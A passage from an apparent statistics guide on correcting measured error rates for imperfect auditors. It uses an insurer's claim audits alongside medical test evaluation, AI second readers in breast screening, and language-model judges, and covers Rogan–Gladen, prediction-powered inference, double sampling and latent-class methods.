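The retests brought the specificity estimate closer to the truth, as the defenders claimed, but more than doubled the error in the sensitivity estimate. Both tests had missed the same six sick people, and discrepant analysis counted all six as healthy. Which effect is larger depends on how many infections both tests miss, which the retests cannot measure.

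FDA calls discrepant analysis "just a more complicated wrong solution" and recommends publishing the original comparison unchanged. To estimate accuracy, a researcher must apply a reference standard to the disagreements and to at least some of the cases on which the tests agree. This is the same remedy as the insurer's random check.

Checking only the disagreements can still show which of two methods makes fewer errors, and by how many. In FDA's example, the nine retests show that the new test made seven fewer mistakes than the old one, because mistakes that both made don't affect the difference. The retests alone can't distinguish the actual totals, 8 and 15, from 1 and 8. An insurer that wants to know which of two versions of its software is better can therefore run both on the same random sample of incoming claims and adjudicate only those on which they differ. Suppose they differ on 50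 of 2,000 claims, and a reliable adjudicator sides with the new version on 35 and the old one on 15. The new version then makes 20 fewer errors in the sample, so its error rate is one percentage point lower, however many errors the two versions share.

Researchers still use discrepant testing, though the dispute over it has ended. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, a paper on laboratory evidence, gives it as an example of how researchers introduce bias. Yet *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* compared two tests for respiratory viruses, retested only the specimens on which they disagreed and used the majority of the three results to judge both tests. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* took the better approach of investigating the disagreements and reporting the findings without using them to recalculate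 the test's accuracy.

Giving everyone the same set of comparison tests avoids selective retesting but does not guarantee a correct answer. One later method for chlamydia classified people as infected if at least two of four comparison tests were positive. *Evaluation of screening tests for detecting Chlamydia trachomatis* (2012) examined the bias this rule introduces.

### Whether panels discount an AI's objections

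If the insurer used a language model as one of its auditors, a human adjudicator would have to settle cases where the model and a human auditor reached different verdicts, and might give the model's verdict too little weight. Breast-screening programmes have begun to study this problem because some now use AI as one of the two readers.

In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists met to discuss each mammogram that a radiologist or the AI had flagged, and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives these results:

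| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI | 4.6% | 22% |
| Two radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| One radiologist and AI | 38.6% | 25% |

For every 1,000 mammograms that only the AI flagged, the panel recalled 46 women and found about ten cancers. For every 1,000 that only one radiologist flagged, it recalled 142 women and found about five. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports the numbers behind the last two rows. The panel recalled 360 of the 629 women whom two radiologists had flagged, and about nine of those recalled (2.5%) had cancer. It recalled 244 of the 632 whom one radiologist and the AI had flagged, and about 61 of those recalled had cancer.

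The panel evidently demanded more evidence before it acted on the AI's opinion. This does not prove that it dismissed too many of the AI's flags. The AI may have flagged some obvious cancers and many harmless spots, in which case a strict panel would recall few women and find cancer in a large share of them. To settle the question, researchers need to know how many of the women whose flags the panel dismissed had cancer. According to AuntMinnie, the investigators planned to examine this after a longer follow-up.

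Some of the dismissed women probably had cancers that were missed. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* found that women whose mammograms a panel had discussed and dismissed were more likely to have cancer diagnosed later than women whom both readers had cleared without discussion. An objection can be informative even when it is overruled, so an insurer might also include claims cleared after an objection in its random checks.

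#### A British study with longer follow-up

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took old mammograms from two London screening centres and replaced the second reader's original opinion with that of an AI system from Google. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's usual rules. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every proposed recall. The final analysis included 45,602 women, with more than three years of follow-up.

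The follow-up revealed 371 cancers that the original screening had not detected. Doctors diagnosed them either between screenings or at the next round. Two human readers had flagged about 51 of these between them, and 21 were still marked for recall after arbitration. One human reader and the AI had flagged about 124 between them, and 31 were still marked for recall. Pairing a reader with the AI therefore gave many more early warnings, but arbitration removed most of the advantage.

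Distrust of the AI was probably not the only reason. In total, the arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. Experts had recorded where the cancer was for 84 of them, and in 36 of those cases the AI had marked only the wrong places, so the arbiters were right to reject its marks. The arbiters could also often compare a mammogram with earlier ones, which the AI could not do, and they may have dismissed some correct flags because the breast had not visibly changed.

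The arbiters also overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged for recall. If they had deferred to it more, they would have found more cancers early but recalled many more healthy women. The process with the AI found 49.2% of all the cancers, including those diagnosed later, compared with 48.0% for two human readers. It was just as good at clearing healthy women. It cut human readings by 46%, after allowing for women whose images the AI could not process, but arbitrations rose by 22% at one centre and by 142% at the other.

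The arbiters could see which opinion came from the AI, because its marks appeared on the images while the human reader's opinion was on paper. Warren and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the arbiters were influenced by knowing that an opinion came from the AI or by the marks themselves. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* hid the source from second readers in a random half of the cases and showed human and AI marks in the same format. The second readers dismissed 13 correct flags, all from the AI. They knew the source in seven of these cases and not in the other six. The numbers are small, but they suggest that readers rejected the flags because of something about the AI's marks, such as their placement or the many false marks around them, which hiding the source would not correct.

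For an insurer, this means that a model's objection should include the evidence for it. An adjudicator can check "Treatment date 29 December, ten earlier sessions in 2025", but can easily dismiss a bare "deny".

### When reviewers gain from clearing errors

An adjudicator may also have an interest in the result, as happened in the quality control of SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. Caseworkers make most decisions about who receives benefits and how much, so the errors are largely human, but the audit resembles the insurer's. Each state reviews a random sample of its cases. Federal reviewers then re-review part of it, and the Department of Agriculture uses the differences to adjust the state's error rate.

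States with high error rates could face financial penalties, and for years those with low rates could earn bonuses. In September 2015, the department's Inspector General reported that the process had understated the error rate. States had used private consultants and error-review committees to go over cases in which their own reviewers had found errors, aiming to reduce the errors rather than report them. Because this extra review concentrated on cases marked wrong, it could only lower the error rate.

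In 2017, Virginia and Wisconsin each agreed to pay about $7 million to settle federal allegations about their quality control. The Department of Justice said a consultant's methods had included giving error cases extra scrutiny to overturn them or drop them from the sample. The Department of Agriculture published no national error rate for fiscal years 2015 and 2016, after finding problems with the data from 42 of 53 state agencies. The rate rose from 3.66% for 2014 to 6.30% for 2017. More honest reporting may not explain all of the increase, because the review procedures had changed and caseworkers may have made more mistakes.

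The federal re-review was meant to correct the states' figures, but it could do so only to the extent that federal reviewers saw the same evidence as the states. If a state drops a case or leaves a document out of the file, a second reviewer may reach the same wrong conclusion. An insurer faces a similar risk if the manager responsible for the software also chooses the adjudicator. An adjudicator who wrongly cleared a quarter of the 32 real errors would lower the reported error rate from 1.6% to 1.2%. To detect this, the insurer could have someone independent of that manager re-review a random share of all sampled claims, using the original documents.

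### What appeals can show

Appeals are also a one-sided check, because the people affected choose which decisions are reviewed. Even so, organisations sometimes cite the share of successful appeals as evidence of their decisions' accuracy.

Suppose the insurer's software denies 10,000 claims in a year and 500 of the denials are wrong, an error rate of 5%. Patients appeal 300 denials, and a reliable reviewer finds that 150 of these were wrong. A critic could point out that half of all appeals succeed, but that figure overstates the error rate across all denials because patients with good cases are more likely to appeal. The insurer could reply that it had to reverse only 1.5% of its denials, which understates the error rate because patients did not appeal the other 350 wrong ones.

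The success rate can also change even if the software stays the same. If the insurer introduced a long appeal form, perhaps only 100 patients would complete it, most of them with strong cases. The share of successful appeals might rise to 80%, although fewer patients would get their money.

Successful appeals still help find faults, since the reviewer's reasons may point to a rule that the software misapplies. To estimate how often the software wrongly denies claims, the insurer would also have to review a random sample of the 9,700 denials that nobody appealed. A sample of 200 would contain about seven wrong denials.

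## Correcting an error rate with a measured auditor accuracy

The insurer's auditor marks 3.56% of approvals wrong when only 2% are. An insurer that knows how accurate its auditor is can work backwards from the first figure to the second. Rearranging the formula for the apparent rate gives:

true error rate = (apparent error rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper on screening tests. For the insurer it gives (0.0356 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0156/0.78, or 2%. The numerator subtracts the auditor's 2% false-alarm rate, and dividing by 0.78 reverses the shrinkage that also affects comparisons between systems.

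In practice the insurer has to measure the auditor's accuracy with a validation sample, a set of audited cases that also receive a reference label. It can use a separate set of cases or have an expert recheck a random part of the audit itself. Both methods assume that the expert is always right, which Lyberg doubted.

### Negative estimates and weak auditors

The formula can give an impossible, negative error rate. If the auditor flagged only 35 of the 2,000 claims, the apparent rate would be 1.75%, less than false alarms alone should produce, and the corrected rate would be −0.3%. With 500 correct approvals in the validation sample, the insurer would get a negative estimate about one time in fifty, mostly because the auditor happened to raise unusually many false alarms in that sample.

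A negative estimate means the audit cannot distinguish the true rate from zero. The insurer can report it as zero, but it should keep the negative figure if it plans to average several audits. Otherwise the average would be too high, because raising negative estimates to zero reduces the underestimates but leaves the overestimates unchanged.

The formula also magnifies chance variation in the apparent error rate, especially when the auditor is inaccurate. One extra percentage point in the apparent rate adds 1.3 points to the corrected rate for the insurer's auditor and two points for the lenient one. For an auditor who catches 30% of errors and passes 80% of correct decisions, it adds ten points. The formula can't give a corrected rate for the auditor who flags claims at random, because it becomes zero divided by zero.

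Correction can therefore make an estimate worse. Fiedler cites Greiner's 2003 finding that the corrected rate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. For the lenient auditor, the raw figure of 1.49% has a root mean square error of 0.58 percentage points. The corrected figure would have an error of 0.85 points if the insurer measured this auditor's accuracy on 500 right and 100 wrong approvals. The same correction reduces the error from 1.6 points to 0.95 for the original auditor, whose raw figure is much further off.

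### How precise the corrected rate is

The margin of error must cover chance in the audit and in both accuracy figures. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance with one part for each. With *A* for the apparent rate, *p* for the corrected one, *n* for the number of audited claims, and *r* and *w* for the numbers of right and wrong validation cases, it is:

variance ≈ [*A*(1 − *A*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*r* + *p*² × Se(1 − Se)/*w*] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

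With 2,000 audited claims, 500 right validation cases and 100 wrong ones, the parts are very unequal.

| Source of uncertainty | Standard error from this source alone | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| The 2,000 audited claims | 0.53 points | 31% |
| Specificity, from 500 right cases | 0.79 points | 68% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 wrong cases | 0.10 points | 1% |

Together they give a standard error of 0.95 points, so the 95% interval is 2% plus or minus 1.9 points. That is more than twice as wide as the conventional interval around 3.56%. Even if the auditor read all 100,000 claims, the margin would fall only to about 1.6 points, because the insurer would still be unsure of the specificity.

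Specificity matters so much because errors are rare. The formula multiplies the uncertainty about specificity by (1 − *p*)², which is almost one, and the uncertainty about sensitivity by *p*², which is 0.0004. An insurer that wants a precise error rate should therefore put most of its validation effort into correct approvals, even though wrong ones may seem more informative. The possible splits of 600 validation cases compare as follows.

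| Right cases | Wrong cases | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 2.2 points |
| 500 | 100 | 1.9 points |
| 567 | 33 | 1.8 points |
| 588 | 12 | 1.9 points |

The third row is the best split, but the exact numbers hardly matter as long as most cases are right ones. Lee and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that uses the apparent rate in place of the unknown true one. It gives about 537 right cases and 63 wrong ones, and the margin is still about 1.8 points. The fourth row shows what a random draw of 600 approvals would contain on average. Its twelve wrong approvals are far too few to measure how well the auditor catches errors, but they are almost enough for correcting the rate. Using more right cases narrows the margin considerably, to 1.3 points with 2,000 right cases and 100 wrong ones.

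The plain formula is unreliable when the validation sample is small. If the insurer used only 50 right cases, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that the auditor raised no false alarms. The formula would then treat the specificity as exactly 100%, with no uncertainty. Lee and colleagues use an interval that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014, which avoids this by adding one success and one failure to each accuracy count, and about two of each to the audit count. An auditor who was correct on 50 cases out of 50 would be counted as correct on 51 out of 52.

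In the main example, the Lang–Reiczigel interval runs from 0 to 3.8%, and the plain interval from 0.1% to 3.9%. The difference is small, but only the adjusted interval includes zero. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 validation cases, the adjusted interval contained the true value about 95% of the time at every accuracy they tried. The conventional interval almost never contained it, except when the true value was near the rate at which the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out.

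### When expert labels alone do better

If an expert has already judged 600 random approvals, the insurer could report the share that the expert found wrong instead of using those labels to correct the auditor's results. The 95% margin would be 1.1 points rather than 1.9.

Lee and colleagues calculated when the correction would do better, assuming that the first reviewer can read an unlimited number of cases at no cost. In the most favourable case, where half of the decisions are wrong, a reviewer with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% of each. At the insurer's error rate of 2%, such a reviewer would need about 98%. The insurer's auditor, with a sensitivity of 80%, would need a specificity above about 99.1%.

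They measured seven language models against human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat using the human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

A separate validation sample is more attractive if the insurer can use it many times. If experts judged 600 random approvals every month, the insurer would need 7,200 expert labels a year. With a validation sample, it might measure its auditor's accuracy only once. Any error in that measurement would affect all twelve corrected rates in much the same way, so it would distort the trend very little. But the insurer would have to assume that the auditor's accuracy stayed the same all year.

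### Rechecking a random part of the audit

The insurer can avoid that assumption by having an expert recheck some of the claims in the current audit. Bross showed in 1954 that correcting a rate requires knowing how often the reviewer makes each kind of mistake. Evans, Guttman and colleagues trace the idea of rechecking part of the sample to Tenenbein, who published it in the early 1970s as *double sampling*. In his method, a fallible reviewer classifies the whole sample and an infallible one classifies part of it.

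Suppose an expert rechecks 400 of the 2,000 claims, chosen at random. On average, the expert will confirm 45% of the auditor's flags among these claims and find errors in 0.41% of the claims the auditor passed. The insurer then applies these shares to the whole sample. This gives 32 errors among the 71 flagged claims and eight among the 1,929 passed claims, for a total of 40, or 2% of the sample.

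For the National Audit Office's retests, Barnett and colleagues found it fairly simple to estimate the share of wrong transactions by maximum likelihood, which means taking the error rate that makes the observed results most probable. They found no method of estimating the amount of money involved that was best in all conditions, and compared three by simulation. One wrong approval may cost an insurer €40 and another €40,000, so the total can depend on a few large errors that may not be in the subsample.

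Raats and Moors extended an earlier model that covered only missed errors. Raats and colleagues then modelled the size of errors as well as their frequency, allowing for most records having no error. Their estimate of the average error performed better than several earlier ones in a simulation.

*A General Model for Repeated Audit Controls Using Monotone Subsampling* allows for more than two categories and any number of successive auditors, each checking fewer cases than the one before. It also examines samples in which the estimate does not exist. If the insurer's expert rechecked only 50 random claims, the chance that the auditor had flagged none of them would be about one in six, and the insurer could not then tell what share of the auditor's flags were right. The paper's remedy is *stratified* sampling, in which the expert rechecks a set number of claims from each of the auditor's categories.

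### How much weight to give the first reviews

The same expert labels can also correct the rate by subtraction. The insurer measures by how much the auditor overstated the error rate in the rechecked part, then subtracts this from the apparent rate for the whole audit. Statisticians call this a difference estimator. It has become popular for evaluating language models as *prediction-powered inference*, or PPI. A tuned version, PPI++, adds a weight, λ:

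estimated rate = expert's error rate in the rechecked part + λ × (flag rate in the whole audit − flag rate in the rechecked part)

Setting λ to one gives the plain difference. Setting it to zero ignores the auditor and leaves the expert's rate alone.

Suppose the rechecked part contains 18 of the auditor's flags, or 4.5% of its 400 claims, although the auditor flagged only 3.56% overall. The expert finds nine wrong approvals among the 400, or 2.25%. Because flagged claims are overrepresented in the rechecked part, errors probably are too, so the estimate should come down. The plain difference lowers it by the full 0.94 points, to 1.31%. That is too much, because it treats every extra flag as an extra error, and fewer than half of this auditor's flags are errors. Multiplying the 0.94 points by the best weight, about 0.45, gives an estimate of 1.83%.

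In general, the best weight is the share of flagged claims that are wrong minus the share of passed claims that are wrong, here 44.9% minus 0.4%. For *m* rechecked claims out of *n*, the variance is:

*p*(1 − *p*)/*m* + (1/*m* − 1/*n*) × (λ²*V* − 2λ*C*)

*V* is the variance of the auditor's flags, *A*(1 − *A*), or 0.0343 for the insurer. *C*, which measures how closely the flags follow the real errors, is *p*(1 − *p*)(Se + Sp − 1), or 0.0153. With 400 of the 2,000 claims rechecked, the standard errors are as follows.

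| Method | λ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 0 | 0.70 points |
| Tuned difference (PPI++) | 0.45 | 0.59 points |
| Plain difference (PPI) | 1 | 0.75 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.28 | 0.91 points |

This table includes the Rogan–Gladen estimator because it is the same formula with λ = 1/(Se + Sp − 1) when its accuracy figures come from the rechecked claims. Fiedler also shows this equivalence.

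The plain difference would give the insurer a worse estimate than ignoring its auditor's 2,000 verdicts. Flags add noise through *V* and information through *C*. At a weight of one, which the plain difference uses, the information outweighs the noise only if the best weight is above one half, which roughly means that most of the flags have to be right. When errors are rare, even a fairly good auditor can easily raise too many false alarms for this to hold. If the auditor flags claims at random, *C* and the best weight are both zero, so tuning the weight returns the expert's rate and only the auditor's time is lost, while the plain difference would raise the standard error to 0.94 points.

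The first reviews improve even the tuned estimate only modestly. Its standard error is 0.59 points, the same as 554 expert labels would give on their own, so the auditor's 2,000 verdicts add about as much precision as 154 more expert checks would. The insurer would also have to estimate the weight from about 14 flagged claims in the rechecked part, which makes the real gain less certain.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves part of this ranking for large samples. The plain difference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. The best-tuned difference is at least as precise as either, and for yes-or-no verdicts it is equivalent to maximum likelihood. The method audit statisticians had used for decades was therefore already as precise as possible for this design.

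The paper also tested the methods on comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, treating human votes as the truth. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, and the methods could use the human votes on only a tenth of the comparisons. Both judges were weak, with Se + Sp − 1 between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide for Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 for the plain difference and 27 to 30 for the tuned form.

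An interval 96 points wide is almost useless for estimating a percentage, so the tuned form clearly did better in this comparison. But by the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes in each trial would alone give an interval 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges apparently contributed nothing useful. A better estimator can limit the damage from a weak judge, but it cannot supply information missing from the verdicts.

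### Which claims to recheck

The insurer can gain more by choosing the rechecked claims well than by choosing the best formula. A random sample of 400 claims contains only about 14 flagged ones, yet flagged claims are the hardest to predict as right or wrong. If the expert instead rechecks all 71 flagged claims and a random 329 of those that passed, the standard error falls from 0.59 to 0.44 percentage points with the same number of checks. If the expert judged all 2,000 claims, the standard error would be 0.31 points.

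As in the adjudicator's random check of passed claims, each error found among the 329 represents several in the full set, in this case almost six. The expert will find no errors about a quarter of the time, so the insurer should not report a symmetrical margin of error based on the standard error alone.

An insurer that has not yet paid for the first reviews may not need them. If it only wants to know the error rate, and the expert rechecks a random part of the reviews, the first reviews are worth paying for only if an expert check costs more than about nine times as much as a first review. At five times the cost, the insurer would get a more precise rate by spending the whole budget on expert checks. If the expert rechecks every flag, the threshold falls to about three times.

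Many audits with human auditors will fall between these two thresholds. A language model usually costs far less than an expert, so it is easier to justify as a first reviewer if it is accurate enough to be informative. Besides helping to estimate the error rate, first reviews find claims on which the insurer can recover money.

### Reusing an old validation sample

Rogan–Gladen came last in the comparison above, but Lee and colleagues recommend it for a different situation, in which the expert labels come from an earlier set of cases and the error rate has changed since. Researchers often collect such a set once to study how a judge errs, then apply the results to new batches.

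Suppose the insurer's expert rechecked claims last year, when the software was wrong on 2% of approvals. This year the software is wrong on 6%, and the auditor is as accurate as before, so the apparent error rate is 6.68%. An insurer that relied on last year's expert labels would get these results.

| Method | Estimate this year (true rate 6%) |
|---|---|
| Last year's expert rate | 2.0% |
| Tuned difference | 3.4% |
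| Plain difference | 5.1% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 6.0% |

The tuned difference uses last year's finding that 45% of flags were right, but about 72% are right this year because there are three times as many errors to find. The plain difference subtracts last year's overstatement of 1.56 points, which is now too much. Rogan–Gladen uses only the auditor's sensitivity and specificity, which have not changed. Lee and colleagues found in a simulation that only this estimator stayed unbiased when they changed the accuracy of the answers in the validation set but not in the test set.

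The two papers are therefore compatible. An insurer that can recheck part of each audit should use the tuned difference. One that has to rely on old labels should use Rogan–Gladen, which requires the stronger assumption that the auditor's accuracy has not changed.

That assumption fails if the new errors are harder to see. The rival program that made only wrong-year errors had a true error rate of 3% and an apparent one of 2.84%. If the insurer corrects the apparent rate using the 80% sensitivity it measured on its current software, it will conclude that the rival is wrong on only 1.1% of claims. The correction increases the rival's apparent advantage over the current software from 0.72 to 0.92 percentage points, although the rival is actually one point worse.

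Fiedler studied this problem in comparisons of language models. Using the same Se and Sp for both systems divides the measured gap between them by (Se + Sp − 1), which magnifies any part of the gap that comes from the judge. In one simulation, (Se + Sp − 1) was 0.3 for one system and up to 0.6 for the other. At 0.6, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one, and its intervals contained the true difference less often.

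The same thing happened with real answers. On the biology questions, where the judge Mistral Large did so poorly on Gemma 3's answers, Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 (true lead 4.8 points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared accuracy | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, accuracy measured for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
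| Tuned difference, labels for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The uncorrected comparison already favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. Measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Only the tuned estimate put the right model ahead, and its interval still excluded the true difference. When the judge is this inaccurate, the tuned estimate depends mostly on the labelled questions. A second judge gave almost the same result, 13.7 points, so the labelled questions probably favoured Gemma by chance.

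Fiedler recommends measuring (Se + Sp − 1) separately for each system and reporting the difference between them with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing the accuracy figures, but sharing can still mislead when the interval includes zero. The interval for the mathematics questions included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically tied. The test also requires labels for every system, which is much of the work that sharing was meant to avoid.

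### Accuracy measured under other conditions

The auditor's accuracy can differ between the validation sample and the audit even if the software stays the same. The insurer needs wrong approvals to measure sensitivity, and the easiest ones to collect are those that patients, clinics or earlier auditors have already reported. These are probably easier to spot than the average error. If the auditor caught 95% of them instead of the usual 80%, the corrected rate would be 1.7% instead of 2%. This mistake is fairly small because sensitivity has little effect on the correction when errors are rare.

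A mistake about specificity distorts the corrected rate much more. If the insurer chose unusually complicated claims for the validation sample, the auditor might pass 97% of the right cases there but 98% in the real audit, and the corrected rate would be 0.7%. If the insurer chose unusually simple claims, the measured specificity could rise to 99%, and the corrected rate would be 3.2%. The right cases in the validation sample should therefore be drawn at random from the approvals that the auditor normally sees.

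The share of wrong cases matters too, because people demand less evidence of an error when errors are common. In a validation sample with 500 right approvals and 100 wrong ones, one case in six is wrong instead of one in 50. An auditor who noticed this might catch 93% of the errors but pass only 93% of the right approvals, as in the first row of the earlier table on evidence. Applied to the audit's 3.56%, these figures give a corrected rate of −4%. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows for a change in the error rate, but it assumes that the auditor's accuracy doesn't change with it.

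Auditors may also work more carefully when they know they are being checked. If the insurer's auditor caught 95% of errors and passed 99% of right approvals during an announced test, the corrected rate would be 2.7%. To avoid this change in behavior, the insurer can mix the validation cases into the auditor's ordinary work, in small enough numbers that errors stay rare. It can also wait until the auditor has locked all 2,000 verdicts before drawing the claims that the expert will recheck. The auditor then can't treat those claims differently, and the expert measures accuracy for the same software, error rate and workload as in the audit.

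The claims to be rechecked must be chosen at random or with known probabilities, and the expert should judge them without seeing the auditor's verdicts. An expert who tends to agree with the auditor would make the auditor look more accurate than they are, and the corrected rate would stay too close to the apparent one. Recheck results also go out of date, as the example with last year's labels showed.

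### Correcting a model's verdicts

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs of criticisms from different reviewers. The researchers estimated the model's sensitivity and specificity from 164 pairs that people had labelled by hand, then corrected every reported rate with the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

They calculated the intervals with a *bootstrap*, which repeats the calculation on many random redraws of the data. They drew whole papers instead of single pairs because criticisms of the same paper are not independent. They also allowed for uncertainty about the model's accuracy.

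Rogan–Gladen was a sensible choice here because a difference estimator would have needed reweighting. The published accuracy figures imply that 70 of the 164 hand-labelled pairs (43%) matched, while the corrected match rate among the pairs under study was at most about 21%. The labelled set was therefore not a simple random sample of those pairs.

The same figures imply that the model wrongly matched three of the 94 labelled pairs that did not match, so the specificity of 96.8% depends on only three mistakes. Between one human and one AI reviewer, the corrected match rate was 5.1%, with an interval from 0.3% to 9.0%. One more false match would have lowered that estimate to about 3.9%, and one fewer would have raised it to about 6.3%. The study therefore could not establish whether the rate was higher than the 3.4% between two human reviewers. The rate between two AI reviewers, 20.9%, was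 so much higher that the same uncertainty did not matter. A few hundred more labelled non-matching pairs would have helped most with the low rates, just as more approvals known to be correct would help the insurer.

No correction was possible for the automated check in *Catching One in Five*, a study of an agent that takes food and drink orders in conversation. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check that could block a faulty version flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. A check that never flags anything has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100%, so the Rogan–Gladen formula gives zero divided by zero, as it does for the auditor who flags at random.

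Better accuracy figures would not have helped, because the check did not use the model's quality ratings. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. In a later set of 220 conversations, the model noted a suspected fault in 125, and the check still passed them all. An analyst could have treated the notes as the audit labels and measured how often they were right.

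For a check that does flag something, the paper estimates that a reported rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. It calls this a rough illustration. The sensitivity of about 20% is for recurring kinds of fault, while the reported rate is for conversations. The calculation also assumes a specificity of at least 95%, which nobody had measured, and if it were 90%, the corrected rate would be zero.

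A random human recheck would still have worked for the check that flagged nothing. Its flag rate is zero in the whole batch and in any part of it, so the difference estimator reduces to the error rate the reviewers found, whatever weight the automated verdicts are given. Those verdicts would add no information, and the precision would depend entirely on how many conversations people had read.

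## Estimating auditor accuracy when no one is always right

The corrections described so far need an expert whose labels are true, but experts also make mistakes and disagree with one another. An insurer that assumes its expert is always right will blame the auditor for some of the expert's mistakes. Walter and Irwig (1988) note that it is tempting in medicine to assume that a senior clinician is always right, at least compared with junior students. Their paper, *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, reviews what medical researchers can do without a perfect reference.

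### How an imperfect expert distorts the auditor's score

Suppose an expert rereads all 2,000 sampled claims, catching 95% of the wrong approvals and passing 99% of the right ones. The expert is better than the auditor at both, and their mistakes are independent. The expert marks as wrong 38 of the 40 wrong approvals and about 20 of the 1,960 right ones, so the insurer believes there are about 58 errors.

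The auditor flagged only 31 of those 58 claims, which gives a measured sensitivity of 53% instead of 80%. Of the 27 claims the auditor passed, 19 were correct approvals that the expert had mistakenly marked as errors. Even an infallible auditor would appear to catch only 66% of errors.

The measured specificity, 97.9%, is almost correct. But if the insurer puts both figures into the Rogan–Gladen formula, it gets a corrected error rate of 2.9%. This is the expert's own apparent error rate, so the correction has only replaced the auditor's mistakes with the expert's.

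*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) points out that the same thing happens when researchers compare a computer's diagnoses with a physician's and assume that the physician is right. It also describes a partial remedy from 1969, measuring false alarms where the condition is rare and misses where it is common. If half of the approvals were wrong, the insurer's expert would estimate the auditor's sensitivity at 79%, because the real errors would far outnumber the expert's false alarms.

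All this assumes that the auditor and the expert make mistakes independently. If both learned from the same faulty manual, they would share some mistakes, and the estimate of the auditor's accuracy would be too high.

### Planted cases

The insurer can avoid relying on an expert's verdict by creating errors itself. A *planted case* is a claim built by the insurer's own staff, so the insurer knows the correct outcome. For example, staff might take a thoroughly checked approval for a patient who had already used all ten sessions in 2025, and change the treatment date from 5 January to 29 December in every document that mentions it. They could also copy a paid invoice and give it a new number.

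The insurer mixes these claims into the auditor's ordinary work and counts how many the auditor flags. It excludes them when calculating the software's error rate. With 100 planted errors, it could measure a sensitivity of 80% to within about eight percentage points. If several auditors read the same planted claims, the insurer also learns which errors they all miss. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples in the same way when the judges are language models.

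Planted cases only measure how well auditors catch the kinds of error someone thought to plant, which may be easier to catch than real ones. The insurer's auditor catches 90% of duplicate payments and 30% of sessions booked to the wrong year. The auditor would score 90% if staff planted only duplicates, and 60% if they planted equal numbers of both. The score would match the true 80% only if the planted errors had the same mix as the real ones, and the insurer doesn't know the real mix. It should therefore report a separate score for each type of error.

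Lehner (2015), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings*, makes a similar complaint about tests of expert agreement. He writes that on complex problems, about the only way to raise agreement is to choose relatively simple cases, which are unrepresentative.

Planted errors must also stay rare, or the prevalence effect will distort the score. Adding 100 to a sample of 2,000 would raise the share of wrong approvals from 2% to 6.7%. Planting 20 in each of five audits would keep the share at about 3%, but the insurer would have to assume that the auditor was equally accurate in all five.

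Auditors may also recognise planted claims, for example because the invoice number is out of sequence or the file contains no correspondence. If an auditor recognised a quarter of the planted claims, flagged all of those and caught 80% of the rest, the measured sensitivity would be 85% rather than 80%.

### Inferring the truth from repeated labels

Statisticians can also estimate auditors' accuracy from their verdicts alone, if several auditors judge the same claims. They treat the correct answer as a *latent class*, a category that nobody observes directly but that affects what each auditor records. Dawid and Skene introduced the best-known method in 1979, and tried it on five anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients' fitness for surgery. With three auditors at the insurer, it would work like this:

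1. Take the majority verdict on each claim as a first guess at the truth.
2. Calculate the software's error rate and each auditor's sensitivity and specificity as if that guess were right.
3. Use these figures to calculate the probability that each approval was wrong, given who flagged it.
4. Recalculate the figures in step 2 using the probabilities, and repeat until the results stop changing.

This is an example of the *EM algorithm*, which alternates between estimating the hidden answers and estimating the rates that depend on them. If the three auditors have the usual accuracy and err independently, the method ends with these probabilities:

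| Auditors who flag the claim | Number of claims | Probability that the approval was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 20 | 99.9% |
| Two | 18 | 87% |
| One | 117 | 3% |
| None | 1,845 | 0.02% |

The majority vote would count all 117 claims with a single flag as right, although about four are wrong, so it would put each auditor's sensitivity at 85%. The repeated calculation lowers this to 80% and raises the estimated error rate from 1.9% to 2%.

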